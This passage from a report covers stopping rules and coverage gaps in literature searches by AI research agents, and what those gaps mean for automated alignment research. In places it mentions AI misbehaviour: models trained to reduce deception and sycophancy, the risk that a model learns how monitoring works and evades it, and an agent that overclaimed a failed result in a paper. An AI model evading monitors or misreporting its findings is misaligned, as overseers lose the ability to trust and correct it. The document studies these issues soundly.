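The statistical test calculates how likely the latest results would be if recall were still below the target. In one dataset, reviewers had found 45 relevant records and had 5,029 left to read. If three or more of those were relevant, recall would be below 95 percent (45 / 48 = 94 percent). Suppose the reviewers now read *n* of the remaining records at random and find nothing relevant. If three relevant records remain, the chance of this is about (1 − *n*/5,029)³, which falls below 5 percent only when *n* reaches about 3,180. The test requires less reading when the relevant records it has to rule out make up a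 larger share of those left. In another dataset, it had to rule out 13 relevant records among 3,369, which would take reading about 690.

Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, ran 35,000 simulations on five datasets in which reviewers had to find every relevant study. They did not include the statistical test. The rule based on an initial sample worked in 2 percent of runs. It missed at least one study in 58 percent, and in about 40 percent it overestimated the total, so reviewers would have read everything. No fixed share of the records worked as a stopping point either, because finding every relevant study meant reading an average of 2.9 percent of the records in one dataset and 76.9 percent in another.

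In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) argue that a stopping rule should have a stated recall target and confidence level. They note that Cochrane's handbook does not recommend stopping screening early.

The same kind of sampling can estimate how many relevant papers an agent missed because of a ranking cut-off. Suppose the agent took the first 500 of 10,000 results. The auditor screens a random 300 of the other 9,500 and finds 3 relevant papers. The best estimate is that the cut-off excluded 95 relevant papers (9,500 × 3/300), though the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 275. Finding no relevant papers in a small sample is only weak evidence that the agent missed none. Zhang and Chang rechecked 50 records that they had not selected and found no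 eligible study, but even if 6 percent of such records were eligible, a sample of 50 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

### Stopping when the conclusion is settled

Some reviewers care less about recall than about whether more papers would change the answer. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, tested a stopping rule for this purpose on 135 results from Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests. When the question is whether a test detects more than 75 percent of people with a disease, the rule stops the review once the confidence interval around the current estimate lies entirely above or below 75 percent.

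At that point, the reviewers had read 42 percent of the relevant studies on average, and their conclusion matched the one drawn from all the relevant studies in 93 percent of cases. They skipped 74 percent of the records. But an older rule, which stops when new relevant studies become scarce, let them skip 75 percent, and the conclusions matched in 98 percent of cases. The new rule's clearer advantage was that it more often kept reviewers reading when the evidence was too weak for a firm answer.

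A confidence interval is also calculated as if the studies read so far were representative. If an agent's first results lean to one side, the interval can quickly narrow around the wrong answer.

### Rules for when an agent stops searching

An agent that writes its own queries has no fixed set of records to sample from. The instructions in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) tell the agent to stop when, among other conditions, it judges that more searching would bring very little benefit. The agent makes that judgment without an estimate of what it has missed.

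*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) uses a more measurable signal, the share of new documents in recent results. This share may drop because the agent keeps sending similar queries, so the system also measures how similar the queries are and can steer the agent in another direction before it stops searching. This is a sensible way to keep an agent from repeating itself, but new documents also stop appearing when the index has no more to return, even if many relevant papers exist elsewhere.

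Another approach is to fix the set of candidates in advance. *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (2026) limits the candidates to a network of papers connected by citations, ranks them and returns a set number. An auditor can then see every candidate and sample the rejected ones. Any paper outside the network is in the coverage gap.

### Changing one part of the search

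An auditor can also repeat the search with one change and see which new relevant papers appear. If the only change is a library login, the new papers were probably missed because the original search lacked access to them. The same approach works for a different index, a query in another language, or a longer list of results.

Li and Zhao used this design to compare five search methods on the same 540 questions. They kept the model, the search system and the limits on the agent the same, so the differences came from the search method or from chance. To judge how much chance matters, the auditor should also repeat the unchanged search several times. If two identical runs differ by ten papers, finding eight more papers after a change is weak evidence that the change helped.

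Changing two parts at once makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose an agent finds 40 papers at first, 45 with a second index added, 50 with a login added instead, and 70 with both. The login adds 10 papers without the second index and 25 with it, so its effect depends on whether the agent has that index. Zhang and Chang describe the same problem in experiments that replace two parts of an agent together. It can arise even when the auditor changes only one setting, since the library login in the Spanish plume test also gave access to Web of Science.

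Unlike capture-recapture, this method finds actual missing papers. The auditor can check whether their results differ from the rest and use the coverage formula to calculate how much their absence changed the average. The auditor still learns nothing about papers that every version of the search misses.

### Which test detects which gap

| Reason a paper is missing | Test that can detect it |
|---|---|
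| The index has no record of it | Look up known papers by DOI and title, or repeat the search in another index |
| The record has too little text | Check whether the search finds known papers that have no abstract |
| No query used the right terms | Test the search on known papers that did not shape the query |
| It ranked below the cut-off | Screen a random sample of the lower-ranked results |
| The agent could not open it | Repeat the search with a library login |
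| The agent rejected it by mistake | Have someone else screen a random sample of the rejected records |
| It is in another language | Search a database in that language |
| The agent missed it by chance | Repeat the search and compare the runs, using capture-recapture or Chao1 |

None of these tests would reliably detect a trial whose results nobody published. Reliably detecting one requires a list of trials made before their results were known, such as the FDA's register of antidepressant trials.

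## Consequences for automated AI alignment research

Alignment research is about making AI systems act as people intend and noticing when they don't. AI companies now give some of this work to AI agents, which read earlier research before they choose an experiment. Much of that research appears on forums and company websites instead of in journals, so a search of the usual indexes could miss a large part of it.

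### How far AI agents now do AI research

In 2026, agents did well on research problems with a score to improve and poorly on open-ended ones.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors. It did all the engineering but gave up its most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests. The original papers' authors rejected both of Claude's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew an AI had written them, which may have made them stricter. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

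*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents' write-ups barely acknowledged the earlier work their methods drew on. The two tests cover only three research questions, and stronger models have come out since.

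The companies report more success on narrower problems. Anthropic had Claude agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is "already practical," but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the gains vanished in production. It reported separately that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout model development, and that Anthropic says people now make less than 10 percent of the decisions about direction.

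Chen, Wen and Kirchner report the largest of these alignment experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small models out of ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Their best methods reduced all ten faults, even on tests the agents had not seen. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on each. That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

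### How earlier research shapes what agents try

In this experiment, four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents then read the survey, tried methods and posted their results on an internal forum.

The agents mostly tried what the best-known papers recommend. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 percent trained the model to prefer one answer over another. All five agents read the same survey, so a method missing from it could easily go untried.

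Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system and repeated the sycophancy task. Without the survey, the agents achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement instead of 29.4 percent. Without the forum, they achieved 17.1 percent instead of 23.3 percent. Removing internet access made no detectable difference, perhaps because the models already knew the main methods. Each version ran only once, and the complete system's score differed by six points between the two comparisons, so chance may explain part of these effects.

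Following the dominant literature is not always a mistake. When a judge accepted only novel methods, the agents did as well or better on the main tests. In a separate audit of the models' behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Agents also cite fewer sources than people do. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' papers had 36 and 16 references, compared with 69 and 52 in the original papers. The original authors were still impressed by the literature review, and an agent may read a paper without citing it.

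*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared reference lists on a larger scale. Agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers published through 2025, in four areas that included automated research. Their citations matched those in human papers from 2026 about 26 percent as closely as the human papers' citations matched one another. The comparison counted only papers that the agents could search, so the difference comes from what they retrieved and chose. A different reference list can be just as good, but expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

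### Where alignment research appears

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected alignment writing from many kinds of sources. The Alignment Forum is a discussion site for alignment researchers.

| Type of document | Number collected |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts on blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Papers on arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
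| Transcripts of lectures and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Full-length manuscripts not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |
| Total | 6,062 |

Only 12 percent of these documents were arXiv papers. arXiv's share of the findings could be higher, because a post can be much shorter than a paper and a newsletter summarizes work published elsewhere. Among the full-length manuscripts, 34 percent were not on arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues also collected 28,259 posts from LessWrong, a larger forum with a wider range of topics, as a comparison group.

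These counts are four years old, and they show where the documents were but do not show which indexes held them. Forum and blog posts normally have no DOI, so an index built from DOI records would probably lack most of them. Volunteers at StampyAI maintain a newer version of the dataset. To check whether the posts are missing, an auditor could run a known-item test by looking up a random sample of its entries in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

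The lookup would need care, because the same work can appear under different titles. arXiv lists the paper by Kirchner and colleagues as *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), while the citation that StampyAI recommends has the other title and an identifier that doesn't fit arXiv's format. The arXiv version of the ten-fault experiment has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). An agent that treated the blog post and the arXiv paper as separate studies would count the same evidence twice.

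AI companies also publish safety results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. A system card can leave out relevant facts that the company has announced elsewhere. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention this.

Alignment papers rely on forum and blog posts as sources. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites posts from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the blogs of Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group. An agent that follows references only between indexed papers would miss these posts.

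Formal reviews often exclude this work on purpose. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research and warns that leaving out arXiv, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum may mean missing important contributions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyzes 69,290 conference papers but leaves out workshop papers and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where new safety tests may appear. Both choices are reasonable for a study of formal publications, but an agent that treats either paper as covering the whole field would start with the same gaps.

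### Two measurements from nearby fields

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex for studies that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, using terms such as "large language model" and the names of well-known models. A row limit stopped the first search at 76,940 records. Repeating the search without the limit added 35,363 more, almost a third of the final set.

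To find what the search terms had missed, the researchers took 132,899 other OpenAlex records from 2023 onward on language models and AI in healthcare. A language model classified a random sample of 9,379 and found 336 evaluations that belonged in the study.

- estimated number missed = 132,899 × 336 / 9,379 = about 4,761
- number found in the same topics and years = 7,138
- share found = 7,138 / (7,138 + 4,761) = 60 percent

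All the missed papers were in OpenAlex, so the search terms caused the misses. Any papers outside the index would further lower the share found. Missing these papers may have done little harm, because they were mostly similar to the others. Gringras and Salahshoor found one clear difference, that the missed papers named ChatGPT as the main model more often and GPT-4 less often.

The other measurement concerns the kinds of documents a search leaves out. For *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) searched four databases, found 1,634 records and kept 116 papers. Chu states that the method systematically excludes talks at the hacker conferences DEF CON and Black Hat, vendors' security advisories, and red-team reports, in which testers describe how they attacked a system. Two reports on real incidents got into the survey only because Chu also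 followed citations.

These exclusions can bias the survey in either direction. Missing attack reports would make agents look safer than they are. But Chu also sorted the papers into 28 categories and found no defenses in seven, where companies may well use defenses they have not published.

Neither measurement gives the share of alignment research that an agent would miss. Alignment researchers may use less uniform terms than people who evaluate named models, which would make keyword searches harder. But the field is small and its papers cite one another, so an agent could find many of them by following references.

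### Work that is withheld, unpublished or kept out of training data

In October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It said that AI tools had made such papers quick to write and that it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month. The rule does not apply to papers with new results, but much alignment writing consists of arguments about future systems, and authors who want to publish these without peer review now have to post them elsewhere. The rule also keeps out many poor reviews that could mislead an agent, so its overall effect on searches is unclear.

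Negative results are probably a larger gap. Researchers have little incentive to write up a training method that failed, and companies may keep results private for commercial or security reasons. This gap is hard to measure because alignment research has nothing like the FDA's register of drug trials. In the ten-fault experiment, the agents tried 1,601 methods across all runs, and the main results concern the best one for each fault. The agents could read about one another's failures on their internal forum, but a later agent that has only the paper would learn little about most of those failures.

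A company can also publish a result that nobody else can check. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent, close to the released model's 72 percent. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the early version.

Some researchers want to keep certain safety texts out of AI training data, partly because a model might come to act like the misaligned AIs described in them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in training data can be self-fulfilling, for good behavior as well as bad. Many of its test questions are based on 136 blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and similar documents about AI risk. A filter might remove documents like these, which an alignment researcher would want to read.

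Another reason is that a model could learn how safety tests and monitoring work, and use that knowledge to evade them. Test questions in the training data can also inflate a model's scores. To prevent this, some authors put a unique code, called a canary string, in their documents so that developers can find these documents and remove them from the training data.

Removing a text from training data doesn't stop an agent from finding it through a search, but the model may know fewer of the titles and terms it needs to write a good query. Website owners who block all AI crawlers could also hide the text from searches. Excluding the text from training while allowing searches would do less harm to an alignment agent than blocking both, but it wouldn't help keep monitoring methods secret from the model.

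### How a safety method can look better tested than it is

The figures above show where documents are and how many a search finds. They don't show whether the missing alignment results are less favorable than the visible ones, so the following example uses invented numbers. Suppose researchers have tested 20 times whether a training method reduces deception.

| Where the result is | Tests | Average reduction in deception |
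|---|---|---|
| Papers on arXiv | 10 | 50% |
| Forum and company blog posts | 6 | 20% |
| Unpublished | 4 | 0% |

The average depends on which results the agent can find:

- papers only = 50 percent
- papers and posts = (10 × 50 + 6 × 20) / 16 = 39 percent
- all 20 tests = (10 × 50 + 6 × 20 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 31 percent

An agent that searches only for papers would overstate the effect by 19 points. Adding the posts reduces the error to about 8 points, and no search can remove the rest. The example assumes that failed tests are more likely than successful ones to be reported in a short post or not published at all. If the posts came mostly from companies promoting their own methods, adding them could make the estimate worse.

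Averages matter less when one failure is enough to make a method unsafe. Suppose 19 papers report that a defense withstood attacks, and one red-team report describes an attack that defeats it. A search that has a 60 percent chance of finding each document would return about 11 of the papers and have a 40 percent chance of missing the report. The agent might then write that 11 tests support the defense and none contradict it. If there were three reports of successful attacks and the misses were independent, the chance of missing all three would be 0.4³, or about 6 percent. But if the search excluded red-team reports, as Chu's did except when tracing citations, it would miss all three.

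Ten papers that share a benchmark may also be much weaker evidence than they seem, because training against a single benchmark in the ten-fault experiment did not produce results that generalized. The tests may also be too mild. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) coded a small sample of alignment papers and found no worst-case evaluation in two of its four groups, the one on training on human feedback and the one on models' internal workings. The papers usually stated their limitations, though, so an agent that reads the full text could report them.

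Published tests often use old models too. The median paper in the study by Gringras and Salahshoor evaluated a model well behind the best one available at the time, yet about half of the abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general. These papers concern applications such as medicine, but an agent that reads only abstracts could also generalize too far from a test of a safety method. The setting mattered for Anthropic's weak-to-strong result, and an agent that found the score of 0.97 but not the outcome in production would overrate the method.

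### Web search, human researchers and new experiments

Agents with web search, such as the librarian agents, can read LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company blogs, so the low share of alignment writing on arXiv doesn't by itself show that agents miss the rest. An agent still has to write a query that finds a relevant post and choose that post over papers from prestigious venues. Criticism of a forum post often appears in the comments, which a search tool may not return. Forum posts usually have no peer review, so a search that includes them needs stricter screening. With a log of the agent's sources and queries, an auditor could at least check whether it searched these sites.

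Human researchers also have blind spots, and several of the gaps described above come from reviews that people designed. The ten-fault experiment offers some evidence that people would not have directed the agents better. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea as in 30 runs without one. But all the runs used the same kind of literature survey, so the comparison can't show what a better survey would have added. People in different laboratories read different things and hear about failed experiments from colleagues. Many copies of one model using the same survey are likely to miss the same work, although nobody measured this directly in these experiments.

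New experiments can correct a one-sided literature, and for measurable faults they are probably the best response. On two of the ten faults, the agents began with one standard training method and switched to another when it scored better. But experiments can only correct what they measure. Chen and colleagues point out that when a fault has no benchmark, agents have no score to improve. Their check for lost abilities was also too coarse to catch moderate losses. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the methods still passed the check.

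A weak experiment can also add a wrong result to the literature. In one project that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in a model's data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap." A later agent that found only the abstract might drop a promising line of research.

The agents in the ten-fault experiment wrote a description of each method before they knew its score. A public list of all 1,601 descriptions and scores would let later agents learn from the failures too.
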